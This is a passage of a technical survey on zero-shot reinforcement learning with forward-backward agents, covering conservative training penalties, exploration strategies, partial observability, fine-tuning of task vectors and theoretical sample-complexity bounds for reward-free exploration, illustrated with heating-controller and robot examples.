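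On maze tasks, FB's predicted values rose as Jeen and colleagues made the dataset smaller or poorer, but the resulting policies earned little reward. A developer therefore can't take high predicted values as a sign that pretraining went well. Some errors are easier to spot, because the product of F and B stands for expected visits, which can't be negative. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* found many negative products in trained FB agents, along with some enormous ones.

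### Lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions

CQL, the cautious single-task algorithm that Jeen used as a topline, lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. Jeen and colleagues extended the idea to every task vector by adding a penalty to the FB loss:

L = L_FB + α · (E[F(s, a⁺, z) · z] − E[F(s, a, z) · z])

Here a is the recorded action, a⁺ is an action that the current estimates rate highly, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The full loss has another term that keeps the choice of a⁺ varied. If the network estimates a value of 9 for an unrecorded action and 5 for the recorded one, the penalty is 4α, and training lowers the first estimate and raises the second. The averages run over many random z, so the penalty covers the whole family. A fixed α gave unreliable results, so the algorithm adjusts it during training.

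This version is called value-conservative FB, or VC-FB. A second version, measure-conservative FB (MC-FB), replaces the last z in each term with B(s′). It lowers the predicted visits to every state s′ after an unfamiliar action, as if the action led nowhere. This lowers the action's value only if rewards are never negative, as Jeen and colleagues assume. Under the holiday reward in the heating example, an action that leads nowhere earns 0 and a quarter-hour of gas earns −0.3, so the penalty could make unfamiliar actions look better.

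In a small test of the penalty, Jeen and colleagues removed every leftward action from the RND recordings of a maze. The remaining data was still enough to learn to reach two goals from the upper left corner. Plain FB reached neither goal after a million learning steps because it overestimated the value of the missing actions, while VC-FB reached both.

The main experiment covered 17 tasks with Walker, Quadruped, a robot arm and the maze. The data came from RND, DIAYN and a random policy. Jeen and colleagues knew of no clear measure of dataset quality, so they ranked the three datasets by how well offline TD3 performed in the maze when trained on each. A developer who doesn't yet know the rewards has no tasks with known rewards to test the data on. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores.

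| Data | Plain FB | VC-FB | MC-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of 100,000 transitions, all three sources | 99 | 148 | 136 |
| Full datasets, all three sources | 256 | 267 | 271 |
| Full RND | 389 | 390 | 396 |
| Full DIAYN | 269 | 280 | 283 |
| Full random actions | 111 | 131 | 133 |

On the small samples, VC-FB scored 50 percent higher than plain FB and 20 percent higher than CQL, even though CQL was trained separately on each task's reward. But all of these scores are low, since most tasks have a maximum of 1,000, so CQL is another weak topline. The full datasets raised plain FB's score from 99 to 256, a much larger gain than the penalty gave. Nearly every method did badly on the small sample of random actions, because caution doesn't add information missing from the data.

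The penalty raised scores much more on narrow data. Jeen and colleagues also used D4RL recordings of agents practicing a single task, and tested the zero-shot agents on that same task. Plain FB reached 10 percent of CQL's score. VC-FB scored 6.8 times as much as plain FB, still about a third below CQL. The researchers suspect that narrow data require more careful tuning of α.

It is less clear whether the penalty does any harm when the data are good. Jeen and colleagues found a slight improvement on all the full datasets. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* retested VC-FB on full datasets and found that it scored below plain FB in 10 of 12 combinations of robot and dataset, and 7 percent lower on average. On Quadruped with the RND data, VC-FB scored 609 and plain FB 671. MC-FB's average was about the same as plain FB's. On samples of 100,000 transitions, VC-FB's average gain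 was only 9 percent in the retest, compared with 50 percent in the original study. The two studies used different mixes of robots and datasets, and many of the differences are within the variation between training runs.

### Learning from recorded actions only

The same paper introduces BREEZE, which makes FB rely less on estimates for unrecorded actions during training. BREEZE trains an extra network, using only recorded actions, to estimate the best value available in each state. The loss weights errors 99 times as heavily when the estimate is too low as when it is too high, so the estimate settles near the value of the best recorded action. BREEZE then uses this estimate in the training target for F · z, where plain FB would use the value of the action its policy chooses.

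BREEZE trains its policy with advantage weighting, much as FB-AW does. The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. This lets it represent several distinct good actions in one state, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a simpler policy might average them and hit the obstacle. To act, the agent generates several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest F · z.

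BREEZE averaged 442 over the 12 combinations of robot and full dataset, and plain FB averaged 366. Its advantage was larger on the small samples, where it averaged 311 and plain FB 193. On Quadruped with the full Proto data, BREEZE raised the score from 222 to 389. That was still below the 666 to 725 it scored on the other three Quadruped datasets, so better learning made up for only part of what the Proto data lacked. BREEZE's main limitation, according to the paper, is that generating actions with a diffusion model takes more computation.

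### Gathering data for the agent that will use it

The alternative to learning more from poor data is to collect better data. Reward-free exploration means gathering data before any reward is known, so that an agent can later compute a good policy for any reward. Most FB studies leave this to a separate algorithm such as RND. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) argues that the FB agent should collect its own data and look for the experience that would most improve its predictions.

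The agent measures uncertainty by training several F networks that share one B network. If each F network had its own B network, comparing the F networks would be meaningless, because rotating F and B together leaves their product unchanged, so very different F networks could make identical predictions. With a shared B, disagreement between the F networks reflects real uncertainty about where a policy leads.

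At each choice, the agent looks for the z whose predicted value, F · z, varies most between the networks, and follows the policy for that z. Suppose three networks predict values of 4, 5 and 6 for one policy, and 1, 5 and 9 for another. Both average 5, but the agent tries the second policy because it has more to learn from it. The agent doesn't have to choose between exploring and earning rewards, as a single-task agent does, because there is no reward yet. Armengol Urpí and colleagues report that, in several simulated environments, this method learned good policies from considerably less data than other exploration methods. The method ignores what practicing one policy reveals about others, so a better selection rule may exist.

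The 2026 paper *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* takes the simpler approach of seeking out rarely visited states. It studies four-legged robots, which lack large collections of motion recordings like those used to train Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero. When a simulated robot practiced with random task vectors, its data became less varied over time, its policies got worse, and it dragged its feet. A penalty for jerky movements and sliding feet fixed the dragging but reduced exploration further, probably because a robot can avoid the penalty by standing still.

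The proposed method, FB-MEBE, keeps the penalty and changes how the robot chooses what to practice:

1. A separate network estimates how common each visited state is in the data so far, q(s).
2. The system picks a stored state with a probability proportional to (q(s) + ε)^−β, where ε is a small constant.
3. It sets z = B(s), and the robot practices reaching that state.

With β = 2 and ε ignored, a stored state is 100 times as likely to be picked as one that is ten times as common. The robot spends 80 percent of its practice on goals chosen this way and the rest on random task vectors.

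FB-MEBE had the highest average score of the FB variants on 17 tasks that required walking or turning at set speeds, and its advantage was greatest at high speeds. On tasks that required tilting the body, it roughly matched the best alternative, which picked stored states without favoring rare ones. FB-MEBE did better at large tilts and worse at small ones, probably because it practiced ordinary positions less. More exploration at the extremes can therefore reduce performance on the tasks that customers request most often.

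FB-MEBE also relies on some knowledge of the future tasks. Its exploration encouraged variety only in the robot's forward and sideways speed for the walking tasks, and only in three numbers describing the body's orientation for the tilting tasks. Exploring the full state would be harder, because estimates of how common a state is become less accurate as the number of quantities grows.

The policies worked on a physical Unitree Go2 without further training. A person used a joystick to specify rewards for speed, tilt and height, and the robot could, for example, walk forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees. The paper reports these tests qualitatively, without success rates.

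A robot can fall over thousands of times in a simulator, but Jeen and colleagues warn that exploring with a real system may be slow, expensive or dangerous. A heating company would more likely have logs from ordinary controllers, which rarely do anything unusual, than exploratory data. For buildings with no prior data, Jeen's thesis also considers a controller that first explores the conditions where its model's predictions are least certain, then uses the model to plan. In a real house, the occupants would feel the effects of this exploration.

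### When the agent sees only part of the state

The data can also be incomplete because the sensors miss something. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) distinguishes two ways this harms an FB agent. If F and the policy receive incomplete readings, the agent misjudges its situation and predicts the wrong future. If B receives them, the agent misidentifies the task, because the reward labels are attached to the wrong descriptions of the states. For example, an owner may reward warm rooms when somebody is up, but if the sensor often fails to register people, some of that reward will count toward heating an empty house.

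They tested this by adding random noise to the robots' readings or by replacing the whole reading with zeros 20 percent of the time. To compensate, they gave F, B and the policy a memory, which is a recurrent network that summarizes the last 32 readings and actions. A simpler alternative feeds the networks the last four readings and actions directly. The table gives scores over each robot's four tasks.

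| Robot and fault | Plain FB | Last four readings | Memory | Plain FB with the full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, missing readings | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Quadruped, noise | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Walker, missing readings | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Walker, noise | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Cheetah, missing readings | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |
| Cheetah, noise | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |

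Memory recovered nearly all the lost performance on Quadruped and much of it on Walker. On Cheetah, it did no better than plain FB, and both scored far below what was achieved with the full state. Training with memory took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 6 for plain FB. Training collapsed when Jeen and colleagues used a newer memory architecture, either a transformer or a state-space model, for both F and B.

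Memory can also help an agent detect a hidden change in its environment. A few steps are enough to show that a body responds slowly, even if no sensor measures its weight. The researchers trained agents on robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, then tested them at twice the usual values. On Quadruped, plain FB scored 333 and FB with memory scored 704.

All of these agents learned from varied data collected by RND. Jeen and colleagues expect the method to struggle with recordings from a robot that could move only in limited ways, because such data may not contain the movements that reveal the hidden part of the state.

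## Can brief fine-tuning close the gap?

A retargeted agent that falls short of its topline can practice the new task. In simulation, up to 300 episodes of practice raised average scores by 10 to 50 percent over instant selection, as long as the agent adjusted only its task vector z and not its network weights. The experiments did not measure how much of the gap to a task-trained agent this closed, and a 2026 retest found smaller gains.

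### Good policies that the formula misses

An agent may already have a good policy for a task and fail to select it. In the clock example, the agent has goals at 12 and 4, and the forward-backward (FB) formula sends it to 2, where it earns nothing. The agent also has a policy for going to 12 and staying there, which would earn a reward at every step, but the formula produces a different z.

Sikchi and colleagues asked whether pretrained agents often contain such policies and whether a little practice is enough to find them. They developed two search methods, ReLA and LoLA. Both start from z_r, the vector that the usual calculation gives for the reward r, and leave the pretrained networks unchanged.

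### ReLA

Residual Latent Adaptation (ReLA) corrects the agent's estimate of how good its actions are. The pretrained estimate covers only the part of the reward that the agent's features φ can express, so ReLA adds a term for the rest:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a, z) · z_r + Q_rest(s, a)

The first term comes from the pretrained successor features ψ. The second is the return from the leftover reward, r − φ · z_r. In the four-state heating example, the owner gave a reward of 1 for running the boiler while somebody was home, and the two-number z approximated this reward as 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 across the four states. Subtracting the approximation from the true reward leaves 0.5 when the boiler is on and somebody is home, or off and nobody is home, and 0 otherwise.

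A small network learns Q_rest while the agent practices. It has 64 units per layer, compared with 1,024 in the value networks that Sikchi and colleagues trained from scratch as a baseline. ReLA then moves z in the direction that raises the sum of the two terms. For FB agents, Q_rest is the product of the error in the predicted visits and the error in the represented reward, so no correction is needed if either error is zero.

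### LoLA

Lookahead Latent Adaptation (LoLA) trains no value network. It compares task vectors by trying them out:

1. It picks a starting state, which is either a normal start for the task or a state from earlier practice.
2. It draws several task vectors at random from around the current z.
3. It runs the policy for each vector from that same state for a fixed number of steps. It adds up the rewards, plus the pretrained estimate of the return after the last step.
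4. It moves z toward the vectors that did better than the others and away from those that did worse.

Suppose five vectors earn 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. LoLA compares each result with the average of the other four. The best vector beats the others' average of 13 by 5, and the worst falls 5 short of the others' average of 15, so z is pulled toward the best and pushed away from the worst with equal strength. All five runs begin in the same state, so no vector scores well merely because it had an easier start.

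This requires resetting the environment to a chosen state, whereas ReLA does not. A simulator can be reset, but a heating company cannot return a house to the same morning, with the same weather, to try five policies in turn.

LoLA relies mostly on the rewards it collects, so errors in the pretrained estimate in step 3 have little effect. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Sikchi and colleagues used, that estimate shrinks to 13 percent of its value after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 250.

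### What practice achieved

Sikchi and colleagues tested both methods on four pretrained models in five environments, with 64 tasks in total. Three of the models, FB, Hilbert representations (HILP) and proto successor measures, had learned from RND's exploratory recordings of a maze and the Cheetah, Quadruped and Walker robots. These four environments had 19 tasks. The fourth model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid and had 45 reward tasks. Each run lasted 300 episodes, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds.

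Searching for a better z improved on the zero-shot score by 10 to 30 percent in the four smaller environments and by 40 to 50 percent on the humanoid. Within 20 episodes, LoLA gained about 10 percent in the smaller environments and 40 percent on the humanoid. For the humanoid, 20 episodes is a little over three minutes of simulated movement. LoLA was the only method that improved in every environment without an initial drop. ReLA's score fell at first, mainly in the maze.

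The larger gain on the humanoid may come from how Meta Motivo was trained. Its policies maximize a mixture of the requested reward and human-likeness, but the formula for z assumes that they maximize the reward alone. The formula may therefore pick the wrong policy more often than it does for the other models.

LoLA was also faster, running about 2,200 steps per second compared with 14 for ReLA. At those speeds, 200 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about a minute and a half with LoLA and four hours with ReLA.

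By the end of practice, the two methods had similar scores in the smaller environments, but ReLA's task vectors were far from the starting point and LoLA's were close to it. An overseer can check an agent by listing the states that score highest under z · B(s), but this check may become less useful after practice. At first, z is a translation of the request. Practice replaces it with a vector that produced a high return, so the list may no longer resemble what the user asked for. The overseer can still read the reward that guided the search.

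### Fine-tuning the whole policy

Sikchi and colleagues also tried the more familiar approach of updating all the weights of the policy network, using TD3 to continue training the zero-shot policy. In the smaller environments, scores initially dropped much further than when the agent adjusted only z. On the humanoid, every version of this approach lost the pretrained skills within a few steps and did not recover quickly.

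Changing the policy's weights can produce any behavior, including falling over, while changing z always selects another pretrained policy. The standard version also began with an untrained value network, so its early updates relied on poor estimates. Starting from the pretrained estimate and learning only a correction, as ReLA does, sped up the recovery in the smaller environments. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that limiting how far the policy can move might prevent the collapse, but they did not test this.

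Searching only over z protects the agent but also limits it to the policies it already has. The heating agent with a two-number z has no policy that runs the boiler exactly when somebody is home, so searching over z cannot find one. Retraining the network could create one.

### Why the zero-shot policy falls short

To find the source of the loss, Sikchi and colleagues ran a longer search over z, with 3 million training steps from a random starting vector. The agent learned from either the stored recordings or new practice, and it received either the true reward or the version of it that the agent's features could express. The tests covered FB, HILP and proto successor measures on Cheetah, Quadruped and Walker.

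Searching with stored data and the expressible reward raised scores for HILP and proto successor measures by about 10 to 15 percent, even though pretraining was supposed to have already produced the best policy for that reward. The likely cause is that training a whole family of policies at once is difficult, which leaves each one a little short of its best.

Replacing the expressible reward with the true one improved the results further, both with stored data and with practice. Projecting the reward onto the features caused that additional loss. Practicing with the expressible reward sometimes lowered performance, perhaps because the agent reached states unlike those in its stored data, where the features misrepresented the reward. An agent that practices therefore needs the true reward rather than a reconstruction from its features.

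Noise in the estimate of z was probably a minor factor, since the researchers computed each vector from 250,000 labeled states. Starting from the zero-shot z still greatly reduced the practice needed, as ReLA found better policies in 200 episodes than the search that started from a random vector found in 3 million steps.

### How much of the gap this closes

These gains are all relative to the zero-shot score. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a topline, meaning an agent trained to a high standard on each task, so they don't show how much of the gap to that topline practice closes. If practice raises a score from 100 to 140, it closes 80 percent of the gap to a topline of 150, but only 10 percent of the gap to a topline of 500.

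The missing number can't be calculated by applying the 40 percent gain to Meta Motivo's earlier score of 61 percent of TD3's, because both figures are averages over tasks and a percentage gain can be large where the starting score is tiny. On the handstand, for example, the standard Meta Motivo earned 16 percent of TD3's score. If practice doubled that, the gain would be 100 percent, but Meta Motivo would still have 32 percent of TD3's score.

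### A retest in 2026

Asadulaev and colleagues compared ReLA and LoLA with their own method, ZOL, which searches for a better z using only stored data. The table gives average scores for FB agents pretrained on the RND data. Each environment has four tasks, each scored out of 1,000.

| Environment | Plain FB | ReLA | LoLA | ZOL (no practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 809 | 671 | 793 | 822 |
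| Cheetah | 459 | 448 | 513 | 513 |
| Quadruped | 441 | 567 | 481 | 480 |
| Maze | 662 | 658 | 681 | 695 |
| All 16 tasks | 593 | 586 | 617 | 627 |

On average, LoLA scored 4 percent higher than the zero-shot agent and ReLA scored 1 percent lower. Results varied widely between environments. ReLA gained 28 percent on Quadruped and lost 17 percent on Walker. LoLA's gain on Cheetah came from one task, walking forward, where the score rose from 544 to 801.

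Fine-tuning did not help on OGBench's long mazes and object-moving tasks. LoLA succeeded in 42 percent of attempts and ReLA in 39 percent, compared with 45 percent for plain FB, although results varied widely between runs. Sparse rewards are probably part of the reason. If none of the sampled policies reaches the goal, they all earn the same return, so the search has no information about which direction to take. The clock agent would have this problem if it tried only vectors close to the one for 2.

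It is unclear why the retest found less improvement than the original experiments. The researchers were testing LoLA as a competitor to their own method. Their implementation may also differ from the original, since they describe it as based on TD3, with settings for training a value network that the original LoLA doesn't have.

ZOL's lead is also less certain than it looks in the table. The ZOL paper's appendix lists the best settings for each task. When Asadulaev and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings across all 16 tasks, the average score for any given setting was between 594 and 596, barely above plain FB's 593. Most of ZOL's advantage may come from choosing settings task by task, and a customer with a new reward would have to let the agent practice to get the scores needed for that choice.

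### Adapting a humanoid to a load

Li and colleagues searched over z to help the Unitree G1 robot stand on one leg with a 4 kg mass attached to its torso. With the zero-shot z, the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. With an adapted z and the same network weights, it balanced for more than 15 seconds.

The search ran in a simulator and used the cross-entropy method, which tries many random task vectors, keeps the best few, draws new ones near them and repeats. Each candidate scored a point for every moment the right foot was more than 15 centimeters off the ground with no unintended contact, and lost points for movements that could harm the hardware.

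For a leap on a surface with different friction, Li and colleagues adjusted a sequence of task vectors, one for each moment, which reduced the tracking error by about 29 percent.

Each of these results covers a single movement, so they show that the approach can work but not how often. They also go beyond retargeting, because the load and the friction changed the dynamics. Bobrin and colleagues had found that FB agents fail when the dynamics change, and here a different z compensated for the change without new training. But somebody has to know about the load and add it to the simulator before the search can begin.

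The searches take little robot time but a lot of computation. In separate simulated tests, where adaptation improved results on tasks that had gone badly with a 1,024-number z, each search ran for 20 rounds with 1,024 candidates per round, or 20,480 in all. Li and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of search settings and reported the best average for each task.

### Pretraining without rewards, then training with them

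A customer who wants the best performance on one task may prefer to retrain the whole network. *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Levine, 2024) studied whether an agent pretrained for many tasks is a good starting point for this retraining. The usual method, offline-to-online reinforcement learning, pretrains the agent on recordings labeled with the task's own reward and then lets it practice. Kim and colleagues replaced the first stage with reward-free pretraining, mainly using HILP.

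To move from pretraining to fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues find the z that best fits the new reward and hold it constant. In one set of robot tasks, this took reward labels for 0.2 percent of the recorded data. They then rescale the made-up rewards of pretraining and the real rewards to the same average and spread, because the two may differ greatly in size and a sudden change throws off the value estimates. With γ = 0.99, an increase of 0.5 in every reward raises the correct value of every state by 50. Finally, the agent practices, and training updates all the weights of its policy and value networks using both the old recordings and the new experience.

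Kim and colleagues report that this approach matched or outperformed earlier offline-to-online methods across nine environments, some of which used camera images, even though one pretrained model could serve several tasks. They attribute this to the network forming richer internal representations when it learns many behaviors instead of one. If this result holds more widely, pretraining an agent without specifying its task sacrifices little performance when the agent will practice afterward anyway.

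Differences in training may explain why this result contrasts with the collapse of the humanoid's policy. Kim and colleagues kept the old recordings, the pretrained value network and a consistent reward scale, whereas Sikchi and colleagues discarded the recordings, and their standard version started with a new value network. The humanoid was also harder to control, so Kim and colleagues' precautions might not have prevented the collapse.

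Pretraining doesn't always help, as Jeen's experiment with a small, poor dataset showed. In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) note that pretrained agents often do worse than expected once they start practicing, because their value estimates are wrong for the new experience. They also note that starting from a random network is sometimes better. Recordings without reward labels can also teach an agent how to explore. In *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2025) study this as a way to shorten later practice.

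Retraining the whole network also changes what the goal input does. The agent practices with a single fixed z, so training builds the customer's objective into the weights and does nothing to preserve the policies for other values of z. A company that wants to keep selling a retargetable agent would have to store the pretrained original and a separate copy for each customer who pays for this training. If it adapts only z, all of its customers can share one network, with only a few hundred numbers stored for each.

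## What does it cost to prepare for every reward instead of one?

A company that sells one retargetable agent to many customers has to pay for pretraining before it knows what any of them want. Part of that money goes to collecting experience, because the agent must see enough of its environment to serve rewards that nobody has written yet. Theorists have worked out how much more experience this takes than training for one known reward in small, idealized environments. Their theorems don't cover large neural networks, but the training budget of Meta Motivo, the humanoid controller, allows a rough estimate.

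### Counting episodes

Sample complexity is the number of episodes an agent must collect before it can produce, with high probability, a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. It depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A and the number of steps per episode H. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the highest possible return is H.

Suppose the heating controller treats 5 to 10 a.m. each day as an episode of 20 quarter-hours, so H = 20. It has two actions. Its state combines 20 possible indoor temperatures, 10 outdoor temperatures and 5 patterns of who is awake, so S = 1,000. With ε = 0.2, its policy's return may fall short of the best policy's by up to 1 percent of the highest possible return.

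*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent runs K episodes and records what happens, without seeing any reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the records alone. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of people with this problem, such as an engineer who wants one robot arm to do dozens of jobs, or a regulator who needs to check a deployed system against several safety criteria after data collection has ended.

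### The two-phase algorithm

The algorithm by Jin and colleagues has five steps, the last two of which belong to the planning phase:

1. For every state s and every step h, the agent receives a made-up reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. It trains on this reward with EULER, an existing algorithm for single rewards, and so learns how to reach s. The heating example has 20,000 of these made-up tasks.
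2. It changes the resulting policies so that they act at random once they arrive in s. The data will then include every action in that state.
3. It repeatedly picks a policy at random from the whole collection, runs it for an episode and records the result.
4. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If it fired the boiler 50 times in some state and the house moved to a particular next state 30 times, the estimate is 0.6.
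5. For each new reward, it plans with the estimated probabilities, using any standard planning method.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues ignore every state that no policy reaches with a probability above ε/(2SH²). Ignoring one such state at one step lowers the expected return by at most this probability times H, the largest return still available. With S states and H steps, the total loss is at most ε/2.

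For all other states, the collected data include each state-action pair at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could visit it. A good policy for a future reward therefore can't depend on state-action pairs that the data barely cover. Jin and colleagues prove that the estimated model then predicts the return of every policy, under every reward, to within ε. The agent may underestimate the best policy's return by ε, overestimate that of the policy it chooses by ε and lose another ε because its planning is approximate. The chosen policy's return is therefore at most 3ε below the best, and a developer can reduce this gap by choosing a smaller ε.

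### A price of S

Up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs

H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε

episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved a lower bound. In some environments, every reward-free algorithm needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes, whereas the best rate for one known reward is H²SA/ε². Preparing for every reward therefore multiplies the experience by at least S.

The powers of H in the two reward-free bounds did not match, so the exact number of episodes needed was uncertain. Later algorithms reduced the main term to H³S²A/ε². Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that no algorithm can improve on this when the dynamics may change from one step to the next. Learning for one known reward takes H³SA/ε² episodes in such environments, so preparing for every reward takes S times as many. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement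 Learning* (2020) shows that about S²A/ε² episodes are enough when accuracy is measured relative to the total reward of an episode, with H appearing only inside logarithms.

The extra S comes from needing accurate estimates even for the reward that sampling errors distort most. Suppose that firing the boiler in some state leads to one of 1,000 next states, all equally likely, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If the owner had fixed the reward beforehand, giving 500 of those states a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the agent would estimate the average reward as about 0.5, with a typical error of 0.005. But the owner might later give a reward of 1 only to the states that came up more often than the expected 10 times. They make up about 42 percent of the states but 54 percent of the observations, so the agent would overestimate the average reward by about 0.125. Reducing that error to 0.005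 would take about 6.4 million tries, or 640 times as many.

Jin and colleagues proved their lower bound using environments that contain many copies of a situation in which each action leads to many next states with nearly equal probabilities. To prepare for every possible reward, the agent has to learn the probability of every next state in each copy. With one known reward, it only needs to learn the average value that follows each action.

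### When the number of tasks is limited

Few customers would happen to choose the reward that exploits the errors in the data. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) therefore studies how much exploration an agent needs to prepare for N tasks it doesn't know while exploring. Its algorithm, UCBZero, sets all rewards to 0 and gives the agent a bonus for trying each action in each state. Once the agent has tried an action in a state t times, the bonus is proportional to 1/√t, so the agent keeps moving toward actions it has rarely tried. One run of UCBZero replaces the 20,000 separate training runs in the heating example.

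The number of episodes is at most about

log(N) · H⁵SA/ε²

The full formula adds log(N) to another logarithm, which is about 43 in the heating example for a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability. Going from one task to 1,000 adds 6.9, which raises the bound by about 16 percent. Training separately for each task would multiply the amount of training by 1,000.

This result is compatible with the lower bound for preparing for every reward, because that bound depends on a set of rewards that grows exponentially with S. If N is e^S, then log(N) equals S, and the formula again contains S². With 1,000 states, e^S is about 10⁴³⁴, far more rewards than any company would need for its customers.

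The guarantee that needs less data assumes that the tasks are chosen without regard to that data. Jin and colleagues also cover rewards chosen one after another in response to earlier results, and note that designers often adjust rewards by trial and error. A designer who rewrites a reward because the agent failed is responding partly to errors in the data. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the agent learns each reward only from examples, such as a customer's ratings, and prove that the log(N) factor is unavoidable in that setting.

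Ridel and Cohen improved the dependence on H. For a moderately sized class of rewards fixed in advance, their main term is H³SA/ε², the same as for one known reward. They do this by running a single learning algorithm on a changing series of made-up rewards. Roughly speaking, the algorithm tries to maximize the sum of the logarithms of all visit frequencies. Doubling the visits to a rare state then counts as much as doubling the visits to a common one, so the agent doesn't neglect any state it can reach.

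Their bound also has a second term, H⁴S²A/ε, which still contains S². In the heating example, this term is 4,000 times as large as the main term at ε = 0.2, and it is smaller only when ε is below 0.00005. The previous best result, by Li and colleagues, needed an ε below about 10⁻¹⁴. So preparing for a limited class of rewards has been proven to need no extra data only at extreme accuracy.

### When similar states behave alike

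All of these results treat each state as unrelated to the others. An agent that has learned how the house cools at 19 degrees has to learn it again at 20. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, studied environments in which the agent can carry such knowledge over. They assume that a known list of d features, φ(s, a), describes each state-action pair, and that the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

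P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

The agent doesn't know μ, but what it learns about μ in one state applies to every other state, so the number of states no longer matters and can be infinite.

*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an algorithm that prepares for any number of rewards with about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. That is a factor of d fewer than earlier work such as *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). The 2022 paper also proves that some linear environments require d²H²/ε² episodes even if the agent knows its one reward in advance. In the worst case, then, preparing for every reward takes no more episodes than preparing for one, apart from the powers of H.

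The agent saves episodes partly by studying hard-to-reach regions less closely. If every policy is half as likely to reach one region as another, errors about that region do half as much harm, so the agent can tolerate twice the error there. This requires only a quarter of the data, but each observation takes twice as many episodes to collect. The agent therefore needs half as many episodes to explore the harder-to-reach region, and the total stays manageable even if many regions are hard to reach.

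The theorem's value depends mostly on the assumption that the features are known. If a developer has ten features that truly determine the dynamics, d² is 100, compared with an SA of 2,000 in the heating example. Without such features, the developer can give every state-action pair its own feature, but then d is 2,000 and d² is 4 million, more than the S²A of 2 million. The "no harder" result compares reward-free learning with learning for a known reward in the worst linear environments, where the agent must explore every direction either way. Forward-backward (FB) agents have to learn their features from data, and nothing ensures that the dynamics are linear in them, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

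The table leaves out constants, minor logarithms and terms that matter less as ε shrinks.

| What the agent prepares for | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that the hardest environments require |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| N tasks, unknown during exploration | log(N) · H⁵SA/ε² | log(N) · H²SA/ε² |
| Any reward | H³S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |
| Any reward, in a linear environment with d known features | d²H⁵/ε² | d²H²/ε², even for one known reward |

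### Breaking even with 1,000 states

In the heating example, one known reward takes

20³ × 1,000 × 2 / 0.2² = 400 million mornings

and every reward takes 1,000 times as many, or 400 billion. If a company would otherwise explore from scratch for each customer, the general agent breaks even at 1,000 rewards. With 50 customers, training 50 specialists would take 20 billion mornings, a twentieth of the cost of preparing for everything. With 5,000 customers, the specialists would take 2 trillion, five times the cost.

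A company that prepares only for a list of N tasks can break even sooner. Using UCBZero once for all customers is worthwhile from the second customer, compared with using it separately for each. But its bound contains H⁵, while the best bound for one known reward contains H³. With H = 20, the difference is a factor of 400, so compared with the best single-reward methods, the break-even point is about 400 customers. Ridel and Cohen's main term would lower it to two, but only at the extreme accuracy where that term dominates.

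The company could also reuse the data from each specialist to train the next one. The more of the environment the old data cover, the less new exploration each specialist needs, and the later the general agent breaks even.

### Why the formulas don't predict deep networks

For a single known reward, the figure is 400 million mornings, or more than a million years. A heating controller doesn't need that much practice, because the formulas have to hold even in the hardest environment with 1,000 states, where, unlike in a house, no state gives any information about another.

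They are even less useful for a robot. Dividing each of the 358 numbers in Meta Motivo's state into only two ranges would give about 10¹⁰⁸ states, yet Meta Motivo learned to walk, sit and dance from 30 million steps. Its network can apply what it learned in one pose to similar ones, and a moving body never enters most of those states. The linear theorem covers this kind of generalization, but only if somebody supplies the right features.

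The formulas can also be too optimistic because they assume that the agent makes the best use of its data, for instance by counting transitions exactly and then planning. Training a deep network doesn't guarantee this, and FB training may not even converge. The exploration methods in the theorems also differ from those used in practice. One popular method is to spread visits as evenly as possible, as FB-MEBE does for a few chosen quantities, but Jin and colleagues calculate that the method's known guarantee requires a number of episodes that grows with S⁵.

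An episode count also doesn't translate directly into money or waiting time, because a simulator can run thousands of episodes at once. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) finds that agents exploring together can learn the dynamics in H rounds if there are enough of them (the number needed grows polynomially). In the paper's hardest environment, a standard parallel method called A3C would need about 2ᴴ rounds before it reached any reward. With H = 20, A3C would need about a million rounds instead of 20.

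### What Meta Motivo cost

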